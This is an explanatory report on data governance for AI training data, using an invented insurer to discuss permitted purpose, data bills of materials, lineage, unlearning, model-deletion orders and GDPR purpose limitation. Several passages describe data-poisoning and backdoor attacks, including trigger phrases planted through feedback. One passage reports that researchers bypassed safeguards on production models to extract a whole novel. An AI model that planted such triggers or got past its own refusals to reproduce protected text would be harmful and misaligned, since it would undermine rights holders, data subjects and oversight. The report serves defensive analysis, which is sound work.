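# Data governance as a security control for AI: permitted purpose, data bills of materials and lineage

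## How data reaches an AI model and what data governance controls

An AI model that reads letters, answers questions or recognises pictures consists mainly of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers in many small steps until the model's outputs come close to the examples its developers supplied. These examples are training data, a term that covers all data used to set the parameters, from the first bulk of text to the ratings users give months later. No programmer writes the model's decision rules. It learns them from the training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules.

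Data governance is the rules, records and checks that determine who may use which data for what purpose, and show whether people followed the rules. Organisations practised it long before they trained AI models, largely to satisfy auditors and privacy law. Its use in AI security is newer. Attackers can target a model through its training data, and models sometimes repeat parts of that data. A developer who trains on data without the right to do so cannot fix the problem by deleting the file, because the model has already learned from it.

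### An insurer with three datasets

Take an invented insurer that wants a model to sort incoming claims, so that a burst pipe and a stolen car reach different desks. Its data team has found three datasets:

- Dataset A: 400,000 claim letters from the insurer's own customers.
- Dataset B: 50,000 labelled letters, meaning that someone has marked each one with the right type of claim. The insurer bought them under a research-only licence.
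- Dataset C: a public list of 2 million web links to text and images.

The team wants to use C to give the model a general grounding in language and pictures, B to teach it the categories, and A to fit it to the way these customers write. The files open and most of the links work, but that doesn't establish whether the team is permitted to train on the material or who has handled it along the way.

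### From collection to feedback

Developers of large models collect much of their data from the open web with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages, and add datasets that they buy, license or already hold. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, a language model from the US developer Anthropic, lists openly available web material, datasets from both public and private sources, and synthetic data, meaning data that other models produced. Anthropic (2026) says it collected text and images for a later model, Claude Opus 5, from March 2024 to July 2026. There is too much data for people to read it all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters makes best use of its computing budget with about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data.

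At this stage, anyone who can edit a page that a crawler will visit can alter the data without breaking into anything. Link lists like dataset C contain web addresses but not the content itself. If a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put different material at the listed address. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, reports that this can cost as little as $60 in some cases. The seller of a ready-made dataset can also alter it. The developer itself can misuse data by training on letters whose writers never agreed to this use, or on texts whose licence forbids it.

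Once the data is in the organisation's own storage, only employees, contractors and anyone with a stolen password can change it. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and developers, warns that one leaked credential with permission to modify a dataset can affect every model that later trains on it.

Raw data is seldom fit for training, so teams then clean and label it. They remove duplicates, deal with missing values, strip out card numbers, merge sources that use different formats and mark examples with the right answer. Each step changes the dataset. Google gives the example of an insider who mislabels some of the images for an abuse detector, and adds that a bug in an automatic labelling program can do similar damage. At the insurer, a contractor labelling the letters in A could mark every claim from one repair shop as routine. Cleaning is also the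 main chance to remove personal details that the model might otherwise memorise and later disclose.

Pre-training uses most of the data to set the model's parameters, which for a language model means learning to predict the next token. People rarely handle individual examples at this stage, but the training program reads them all, and its authors and operators control what it reads. Google describes how code with more access than it needs could silently alter data during training or write to storage that holds other models' data. Excess access also makes data easier to misuse. If the insurer's training job can read the whole company archive, one wrong folder name can bring in medical files.

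Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset that teaches a particular task. NIST reproduces an example pipeline for OpenAI's InstructGPT model, in which pre-training uses a large amount of low-quality internet text and fine-tuning uses a small number of ideal answers. The people who write or select those answers can insert their own. Many organisations start with a model that someone else pre-trained, so they rely on training data they have never seen. Researchers have found hidden behaviours planted in pre-trained models that survived fine-tuning by the new owner.

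Feedback comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Raters can therefore poison the model through their ratings. NIST reports attacks on this stage that make the model drop its restrictions whenever a user types a particular word or phrase. Once a product is in use, its customers also supply feedback, and the company may be tempted to train on messages that customers sent for another purpose. The NSA and its partners advise handling new data and user feedback to the same security standard as the original training data. For the insurer, that would include the corrections its claims handlers make when the model sends a letter to the wrong desk.

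### Confidentiality, integrity and authorised use

Several kinds of harm can occur across these stages, and they call for different defences. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data or extract it from the model afterwards. Integrity means nobody has changed the data without authority. Authorised use means the organisation is entitled to use the data as it does. Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, describe the aim of data controls in nearly the same terms, as "privacy, integrity, and authorized use".

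Security specialists have not always treated the right to use data as their concern. They traditionally focused on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and left questions of entitlement to lawyers. However, the ODNI's *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, includes unauthorised use in its definition of data security, alongside unauthorised discovery, access, modification and destruction. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, lists unauthorised training data separately from poisoned data and disclosure of sensitive data. Its examples of unauthorised training data are user data used without consent, copyrighted work used without a licence, and data whose use the law restricts.

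The separation matters because data can meet one goal and fail another. The insurer can encrypt dataset B, limit it to two readers and confirm that it matches the seller's copy exactly, but training a commercial claims model on it would still break the licence. Conversely, the insurer might be allowed to train on a letter in dataset A that a dishonest employee has altered.

Access permissions, the usual tool of a security team, do not close this gap by themselves. Curry and Beanish define one control as making sure that all training data "is authorized for the intended purposes", but most of the products they recommend for it control who can open a file or a table, though they also recommend a catalogue with central policies on data usage. An analyst with a legitimate right to read B for research can still read it when she starts work on the commercial model, even though her purpose has changed.

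Under the principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law, an organisation that collected data for stated purposes may not use it for incompatible ones. Consent, contracts and licences set further limits, and a permitted purpose is a use that the law and all of these allow. B fails this test on its licence alone, while A is less clear because customers wrote those letters to have a claim settled and probably did not think about models.

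An organisation needs to know the history of its data to answer such questions. Provenance is where the data came from, who made it and how they collected it. Lineage is the record of every step in which the data moved or changed between its source and a model. For dataset B, the provenance would include the seller and how the seller obtained the letters. The lineage would show that the insurer's team removed 3,000 duplicates in March and merged the remainder with A. Usage varies, and Google follows the software industry in using provenance as the broader term, which also covers details of the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures.

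Data poisoning is a deliberate attack on integrity in which someone puts chosen material into training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker may want the model to work badly in general, to fail on a few selected inputs, or to behave normally until a secret trigger appears. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, where the attacker changes the dataset, from indirect poisoning, where the attacker contaminates a source such as a public website and waits for someone to collect it. The insurer's contractor would be poisoning the data directly, while the buyer of a lapsed domain on list C would be doing it indirectly and might never have heard of the insurer.

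### The claim in "SAIF in the real world"

*SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone, connects permission, records and security in a few sentences. Both work in the office of the chief information security officer at Google Cloud. The paper is a guide to applying Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of six broad security principles launched in June 2023, over the life of a model. Chuvakin (2025) announced the paper on 10 April 2025 in *Demystifying AI Security* and called data governance "the Foundation".

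The paper divides an AI system into four dimensions: data, infrastructure, application and model. Infrastructure is the machinery, owned or rented, on which the model trains and runs. Application covers both software development and the product through which people reach the model, such as a chatbot. Data could count as part of the model, the paper concedes, but it is treated separately because governance begins before a model exists. The paper calls whether the data is "allowed for that purpose" "an important first question".

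They then recommend finding out where sensitive data sits and keeping a data bill of materials along with the data's lineage. Like a parts list in manufacturing, a data bill of materials is a structured, machine-readable record of the datasets behind a model. It gives each dataset's origin, licence, sensitivity and hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Chuvakin and Stone expect these records to keep data use in line with its intended purpose, map the associated risk and provide baselines for detecting tampering. Their guide puts the permission question in the first of six stages, while the organisation is defining the problem. The bill of materials follows at data collection, and during model development staff can check suspected poisoning against it.

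This reasoning is plausible, but some of the benefits are less secure than others. The paper says that the records *ensure* proper use, but a record cannot do that. The insurer's bill of materials could list B as "research only" while the training job ran to completion. A person or program has to read the entry and have the power to stop the job. The tampering baseline is also limited, because a hash taken on the day of purchase will reveal a later change to B but will still match if the letters were already bad when the seller shipped them. The paper's definition of data governance also fits poorly with its first question, since it requires data to be secure, private, accurate, available and usable but leaves out whether anyone is entitled to use it.

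Chuvakin and Stone also offer no measurements, such as experimental results or incident counts, and do not compare organisations that keep such records with those that don't. Chuvakin wrote in the announcement that the team had "put these principles to the test", but the paper contains no test results. It is guidance from a vendor that sells data catalogues and security tools, and its claims need support from other sources.

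### What the security agencies advise

Some of that support comes from governments. The NSA wrote its May 2025 sheet with two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, and with the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, where third-party data may be inaccurate or poisoned when it arrives, or corrupted by someone afterwards. The second is maliciously modified data, which covers deliberate manipulation, though the agencies also include bias, duplicates and missing documentation here. The third is data drift, in which real-world inputs gradually move away from the data that the model learned from, as would happen to the insurer if many of its accident claims began to involve electric scooters. Drift is not an attack, and the agencies suggest using the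 pace of change to distinguish the two, since slow change points to drift and abrupt change to an intruder.

The sheet lists ten practices for owners of AI systems: use reliable sources and track provenance; verify integrity in storage and transport; digitally sign datasets and their revisions; use trusted infrastructure; classify data and control access; encrypt it; store it securely; apply privacy-preserving techniques; delete it securely; and keep reassessing risk. The sheet supports much of what Chuvakin and Stone say about tampering and gives more detail on methods. The agencies want a signed database that accepts only additions, and they want its certificate checked before a training run, which should not go ahead if the check fails.

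None of the ten practices checks licence, consent or purpose. The agencies come closest in their introduction, where they quote the intelligence community's definition of data security, which refers to unauthorised use, and ask that data be free of "unauthorized content". An insurer could carefully follow all ten practices and still train its claims model on dataset B.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published guidance on the wider AI supply chain in October 2025 and revised it on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance treats training data as one component of the chain, alongside models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. According to the centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions in March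 were advice on revising risk management, quarantining and testing data before it enters internal systems, and testing whether models perform as expected. Under the quarantine advice, the insurer would download the content that dataset C links to onto an isolated machine, scan it there, and move it into internal systems only after it passed.

The agencies agree with Google Cloud on bills of materials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials, the wider record that also lists a system's models, software and infrastructure. It is more cautious about other controls, noting that hashes and signatures only verify data against the source and cannot detect changes made before publication. Eleven months after Chuvakin and Stone recommended lineage as a starting point, the Centre described lineage tracking that would show every change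 since a dataset's creation as still "in development".

The guidance covers permission for data that an organisation gives to AI vendors. The agencies advise the organisation to find out how vendors use this data, and suggest contract terms that restrict its use for training. These steps would protect the insurer's customers if an outside firm handled dataset A, but they do not help the insurer decide what it may do with data it has acquired from others.

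The nearest official parallel to the "first question" is the intelligence community's glossary. In the data lifecycle that ODNI sets out, staff document the relevant authorities, permissions and rules on use and sharing in the first phase, before they obtain any data. If the insurer had followed that order, it would have read the licence on dataset B before buying the data.

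## Why data is checked before training rather than after

Chuvakin and Stone ask about permission first but do not explain why. Novak, Deutscher and colleagues give a reason in another Google paper, *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*: training a large model is "extremely costly", and a second run may not reproduce the results of the first. They therefore prefer to establish what the data is before a run rather than filter it during the run.

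Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Training spreads the influence of data through the model's parameters, so the influence remains after someone deletes the file.
2. Removing that influence later is either expensive or incomplete.
3. A check before training can find the data that does not belong there.
4. A check before training therefore prevents harm that later controls can only contain.

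There is strong evidence that training data has a lasting influence on a model, and much of the evidence that this influence is hard to remove is also strong. The argument for checking data before training is weakest on whether a check can find the bad data, which depends on what is wrong with it.

### What training leaves in a model

A trained model has no folder in which the insurer could find a customer's letter and delete it. At each step of training, a program takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and calculates how that error would change if each parameter moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is called the gradient. The program then adjusts all the parameters at once:

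new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

A single letter therefore shifts many parameters by tiny amounts, and these shifts are mixed with the effects of the other letters in its batch. The next training step starts from the shifted values, so every later gradient also depends on that letter. Subtracting the letter's contribution at the end would not restore the model the insurer would have had without it.

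Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how faint a signal a model can pick up. They added random noise, too weak for a person to see, to 1.5% of the training images for a small image classifier, and kept a copy of the noise. It had no significant effect on accuracy. After training, they calculated a score for each altered image:

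I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

Here ξ is the added noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels of the clean image. The score measures how closely ξ and g line up. If the noise had not affected the model's parameters, the scores would have scattered around zero. Their average was above zero, so the noise had left a trace in the parameters.

Nobody could rebuild a picture from a trace like that, but models can also retain whole passages of text. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 3 and later models from Meta had memorised some books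 about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimate before the study. The researchers then reconstructed a highly memorised book from a single opening prompt.

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against this sort of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the rest and compared the output with the original, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied directly. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

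These results come from single runs with different settings, so they do not rank the four models, which newer ones have since superseded. The researchers mostly picked books that a Llama model was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A model is less likely to be able to recite a letter that occurs once in the insurer's dataset A than a famous novel that probably occurs many times in a web crawl.

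A model can also do harm without reproducing its training data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, notes that a model trained on personal data can still make inferences about people's health, religion or sexual orientation after its owner has deleted the data. Some of these people may never have appeared in the data.

Courts have not agreed on the legal status of memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that text encoded in a model's parameters can be an infringing copy. Two US judgments found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Under the German ruling, a company that deleted its copy of a book after training might still have another copy in the model.

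### What retraining costs

The surest way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Novak and colleagues do not estimate the cost of retraining, which varies greatly with the size of the model and the stage at which the data entered.

The insurer planned to train on C first, then B, then A. If its lawyers object to B, the team can go back to the copy of the model saved after training on C and repeat only the fine-tuning on A, which is a small job. If the problem is in C, the team has to start from the beginning and loses everything it built on C.

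Checking a dataset before training is worth paying for if the check costs less than p × d × R, where p is the probability that the dataset has a problem, d is the share of problems the check would catch, and R is the cost of fixing the problem after training. If there is a 10% chance of a problem, the check catches 90% of problems, and redoing the work would cost $20,000, the insurer should pay up to $1,800 for the check. For a developer that would have to repeat a $50 million training run, the same odds would justify up to $4.5 million. These figures are invented and leave out fines, delays and harm to the people in the data, which R should also include, but they show why the argument is stronger for a large developer than for a firm that trains a small model in an afternoon.

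### Whether a model can unlearn

Machine unlearning is a group of methods intended to remove the influence of chosen examples from a model without fully retraining it. If these methods worked well and took little compute, there would be much less reason to check data before training.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods for making a trained model forget chosen examples. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures, and a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, then gave each method a full list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. These conditions are generous, because the victim of a real attack would rarely have such a list, and a tenth of the training budget is a lot of money for a large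 model.

One of the attacks was meant only to make the image classifier less accurate. The table shows its accuracy on new pictures after the longest repair tested.

| Repair method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, a student–teacher method | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
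| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Reversing the updates from the poisoned images | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poisoned images | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Some of the repairs did far more damage than the attack, leaving accuracy at 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten kinds of picture. Further training on clean images worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it usually failed against targeted attacks on particular inputs. Reversing the updates reduced the effect of targeted poisoning on the image classifier but did not help GPT-2 to a similar degree. None of the eight methods worked against every attack.

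The usual audit of such a repair can also mislead. A membership inference test uses the model's error on an example to estimate whether the example was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on this test, but the hidden-noise test showed that none had fully removed the data. An auditor who relied on membership inference alone could have wrongly told the insurer that its customers' letters were gone.

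The researchers suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction that further training on clean data hardly affects. Experiments on simpler models supported both ideas. But ResNet-18 and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

Later work has made some progress. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that most could remove a backdoor (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off) from ResNet-18, though several failed when the attacker had switched the labels on training examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for owners who know only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced the average accuracy loss from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace poison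 to its source from as little as one input that the model gets wrong, after which the owner retrains without the suspect data.

Retraining itself can fail if the owner doesn't know which data to leave out. Goel and colleagues, in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), altered 1% of a training set and then retrained without the share of altered examples they treated as identified. Even when that share was 80%, the remaining 20% was enough to bring back the harmful behaviour. One unlearning method removed a backdoor with only 10% of the altered examples identified, but it had no effect on another attack, which made the model confuse two categories.

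This finding also shows the limits of checking data before training. A check that catches 80% of the poison leaves the same data behind as a clean-up after training that catches 80%, so a model trained on that data will have much the same fault. Checking early saves the cost of the first training run but does not make the poison easier to find.

### Orders to delete models

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model along with the data, which in effect sometimes makes retraining compulsory. Wilf-Townsend traces this remedy to a 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The order required the company to delete the personal data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms that originated from that data "in whole or in part".

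Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, trained a face recognition system on its users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over this and had kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The final order, in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the models as well as the photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to nearly identical terms in March 2022 over Kurbo, an app that had collected children's information without their parents' consent. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to Lathrop GPM's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

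The FTC used similar language in 2024 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals, but in this case the harm came from how the company used the system. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that deletion has become two distinct remedies, one for harm done in creating a model and another for harm done in using it. The Rite Aid case offers little support for checking permission before training, since a system built entirely from lawfully collected photos could also have misidentified people.

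Supporters of model deletion say a fine alone lets a company keep the most valuable thing it made from the data. Wilf-Townsend accepts this but objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under the FTC's wording, a company would have to destroy a model trained on a billion documents even if only a handful were unlawful and they contributed nothing to its value. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the question, and the FTC had not demanded deletion in every case where it might have. Its 2023 order over children's voice recordings let Amazon keep the models it had already trained for Alexa.

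Regulators elsewhere have adopted the remedy. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers of Apple's App Store would have enough money to pay. The payment company Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on all its users to help build the model, without their consent (PIPC, 2025). The PIPC also fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.2 million. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions in court and lost in June 2026. According to Sung's *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026), the Seoul court held that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover the calculation of a score. Kakao Pay was considering an appeal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

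The latest US case began in 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy promises and that OkCupid had set no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. In March 2026, the FTC reached a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match that prohibits them from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The announced terms do not require the data or any model to be deleted.

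The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid user photos. Nine days later, it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

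Nearly twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion. A careful reader of OkCupid's privacy policy could have seen the problem in minutes in 2014, because the policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and affiliated companies, and according to the FTC, Clarifai was none of these. Similarly, in the Korean case, Kakao Pay could have compared its plan with its own consent form. Both cases support the claim that a check before training can find permission problems. They also show that a company can lose a model because someone else broke a promise, which should worry the insurer if the seller of dataset B had no right to sell it.

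The threat of a deletion order may be receding in the United States, though. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". A developer that checks permission only to avoid an FTC deletion order has less reason to do so than in 2024, but it still has obligations under contracts, copyright and other countries' laws.

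### Permission does not make data safe

Checks for permission and checks for poisoning rely on different evidence. The insurer can find out whether it may use dataset B by reading a licence that exists before training begins. To check B for poison, it has to search 50,000 letters for a pattern that the attacker has tried to hide. Some evidence of poisoning may not exist until after training, since the method in *Delta-Influence* starts with a mistake made by a trained model.

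Complying with a licence can also increase the risk of poisoning. Even if B is free of tampering, the insurer has to give it up because of the licence, and it may then rely more heavily on C, whose lapsed domains an attacker could buy. Dropping B is still the right decision, despite the added risk. A manager who sees "approved for training" beside a dataset should not assume that anyone has inspected its contents.

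The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines suggest that developers set precise criteria and map and inventory the data before collecting it. To keep personal data accurate, the guidelines recommend reliable sources, timestamps and validation before the data goes into a model. These measures are not specifically aimed at attackers, but validation might catch some crude poisoning along with honest mistakes.

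### What later controls can do

Controls applied after training are more useful than the argument for checking data first tends to imply. An output filter, for example, can block an answer that repeats a protected text. GPT-4.1's refusal to continue past the first chapter of Harry Potter suggests that refusals and filters have some effect, but the results for the other three models show that these safeguards work unevenly.

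Limits on access and on the form of the output can give more protection. The insurer's model only has to return a category such as "burst pipe" or "stolen car". If the program can return nothing else, it cannot reproduce a customer's letter, whatever its parameters contain. That protection would disappear if the insurer later turned the same model into a public chatbot.

Differential privacy works during training, so the developer has to choose it beforehand. It adds carefully measured noise to the training process to limit how much any one record can affect the result. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

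Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, including one customer's letter can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 (e^0.1). This protects against memorisation whether or not anyone has identified the letter as sensitive. However, the limit loosens as more records are considered together. For all 50,000 letters in B, the factor would be e^5,000, which guarantees nothing. Novak and colleagues also recommend de-identification, the removal of personal details during cleaning, which gives the insurer an alternative to accepting or rejecting dataset A as it stands.

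None of these measures gives the insurer permission. If the licence on B forbids commercial training, a filter that hides every trace of B from the public does not lift that restriction. The seller could agree to a commercial licence afterwards, but it could demand a high price because the insurer would already have built a product on the data.

### When someone else trained the model

An organisation that starts from someone else's model cannot check most of the data before training. Chuvakin and Stone say their framework applies to both building and buying, but their example is about which staff roles a cloud provider has already set up. They do not explain how a buyer should answer the question about permission for data it has never seen.

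Novak and colleagues suggest that someone who uses or fine-tunes a model may only need to know, for instance, that its training data consisted of videos. Developers can have sensible reasons to keep the details confidential, but a buyer who is told only this can't tell whether the people in the videos consented.

If the insurer buys a model instead of training on C, it can ask the vendor to promise that the vendor had the right to use its training data, and to pay compensation if the model has to be withdrawn. The insurer can also test how the model behaves and check the data it adds itself, A and B. But it relies on the vendor to check the rest of the data, and a contract would not remove a backdoor which that data had introduced.

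### The version of the claim that holds up

The case for checking data before training is strongest when an organisation trains its own model and needs to know whether it has permission to use the data. The relevant documents are available before training, reading them takes much less work than retraining a large model, and technical controls cannot supply missing consent or a missing licence later. The organisation should check permission again whenever it adds a dataset or wants to use an existing one for a new purpose.

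The safety case for checking data before training is more modest. Checking for poisoned data is worthwhile because it can prevent a wasted training run, but a model trained on data that passed still needs testing, restricted access and a way to trace faults to their source. Chuvakin and Stone are right to call permission a first question, as long as nobody takes permission to use data as proof that the data is safe.

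The insurer must therefore set dataset B aside until the seller agrees to commercial use. Dataset A is harder to decide because its customers never signed a licence that says what the insurer may do with their letters.

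## Deciding whether data may be used for a given purpose

The insurer's customers wrote the letters in dataset A to have their claims paid. To find out whether its data team may also train a model on them, the insurer has to answer four questions, which apply equally to data it buys or downloads:

1. What did the collector tell people the data was for?
2. Does the law allow the new use?
3. Do the contract and the licence allow it?
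4. How did this copy reach the organisation?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the data may not be used for that purpose. This applies even when the licence is generous but the use would break a promise to the people in the data, or when the purpose is lawful but the copy is pirated. Often the answer is "unknown", and a team with a deadline will be tempted to treat that as "yes".

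The questions can be answered only for a particular use. A lawyer can say whether the insurer may train a model on dataset A to sort incoming claims by type, but "use dataset A for AI" is too broad for anyone to assess.

### The purpose stated at collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires the purposes stated at collection to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, divide this rule into two duties. An organisation must specify its purposes before it collects data (purpose specification) and afterwards use the data only in ways compatible with those purposes (compatible use).

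A specified purpose is precise enough to show what it covers. In 2013 Europe's privacy regulators advised that phrases such as "improving user experience" are generally too vague. In 2014 the Dutch regulator issued an order against Google because it found "the provision of the Google service" too broad. An explicit purpose is one the organisation states clearly enough for the people concerned to understand. A legitimate purpose complies with the rest of the law, including employment and discrimination law.

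Biega and Finck concede that skilled drafting can satisfy much of the requirement to specify a purpose. A streaming company can replace "improving user experience" with a sentence about personalised video recommendations without changing how it uses the data. The compatible use requirement constrains the company more, because it must then keep to the purpose it wrote. For example, a shop that collects addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by location.

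The insurer therefore needs the privacy notice that applied when each letter arrived, which may differ from today's. Suppose its notices before 2023 mentioned only handling claims, while later ones also mentioned developing software to sort them. The insurer would then have to consider whether developing the software is a new purpose, but only for the older letters. Rewriting the notice now would not change what it told the customers who sent them.

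### When a new purpose is compatible

A new purpose is not automatically forbidden. An organisation can ask people to consent to it, or rely on a law that specifically permits it. Otherwise Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the organisation to consider at least five factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the people and the organisation
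- the nature of the data, particularly whether it concerns health, other sensitive matters or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The article does not assign weights to its factors or set a threshold for passing. The regulators' 2013 guidance recommends considering what a reasonable person in the data subject's position would expect. Biega and Finck consider this difficult because few people know how companies process their data. Expectations also change, so a practice that would have shocked people in the 1990s can become acceptable because it is common.

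They also sketch a test that an engineer could run, in which two purposes might count as compatible if better performance at one goes with better performance at the other. In their example, an outdoor shop collected product ratings to recommend hiking gear and later wants to use them to recommend hiking clothes. If tastes in the two are correlated, the shop could argue that the new use is compatible. A team can measure this, but the test mainly addresses the link between the purposes. The insurer's letters might also improve a model that predicts which customers will claim again, and customers could reasonably object to that use however strong the correlation.

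Compatibility is separate from the legal ground for processing. Article 6(1) requires every use of personal data to have a ground, such as consent, a contract with the person, or the organisation's legitimate interests unless the person's own interests override them. According to the 2013 guidance, switching to another ground does not by itself make an incompatible purpose acceptable. Article 5 treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes if the organisation applies safeguards. An insurer would struggle to show that a commercial claims model qualifies as either.

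### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Lawmakers passed the part on AI separately, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and are still negotiating the changes to the GDPR.

The Commission wanted the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI. Member states opposed this in a draft dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their minds by 21 October, when they agreed the negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article in that text would let developers rely on legitimate interest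 without asking for consent. Many developers already do this, but the practice is legally contested. The Council would also keep the current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition could have removed some datasets from the GDPR, and so from its purpose test.

The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the wording is unlikely to be final before then. The EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the new provision. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, reports that if lawmakers keep it, the authorities want them to add a right to object and more transparency. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that the Council's text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise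 finds that the text makes data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

If the new article becomes law, it would resolve only part of the second question, by confirming a legal ground for training. An insurer that had collected letters solely to settle claims would still have to show that training was compatible with that purpose, unless the final text also changes the compatibility test.

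The AI part of the package amends the EU AI Act, which sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 10(2) of the Act requires providers' data governance to cover how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes other paragraphs of Article 10 but not this one. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

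The insurer's sorting model is probably not high-risk. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but a program that sends burst-pipe and stolen-car claims to different desks does neither. The insurer should record the original purpose anyway, because the compatibility test requires it. But recording the purpose doesn't mean the new use passes the test, because a provider could accurately document that it collected its data for something quite different.

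### India's closed list

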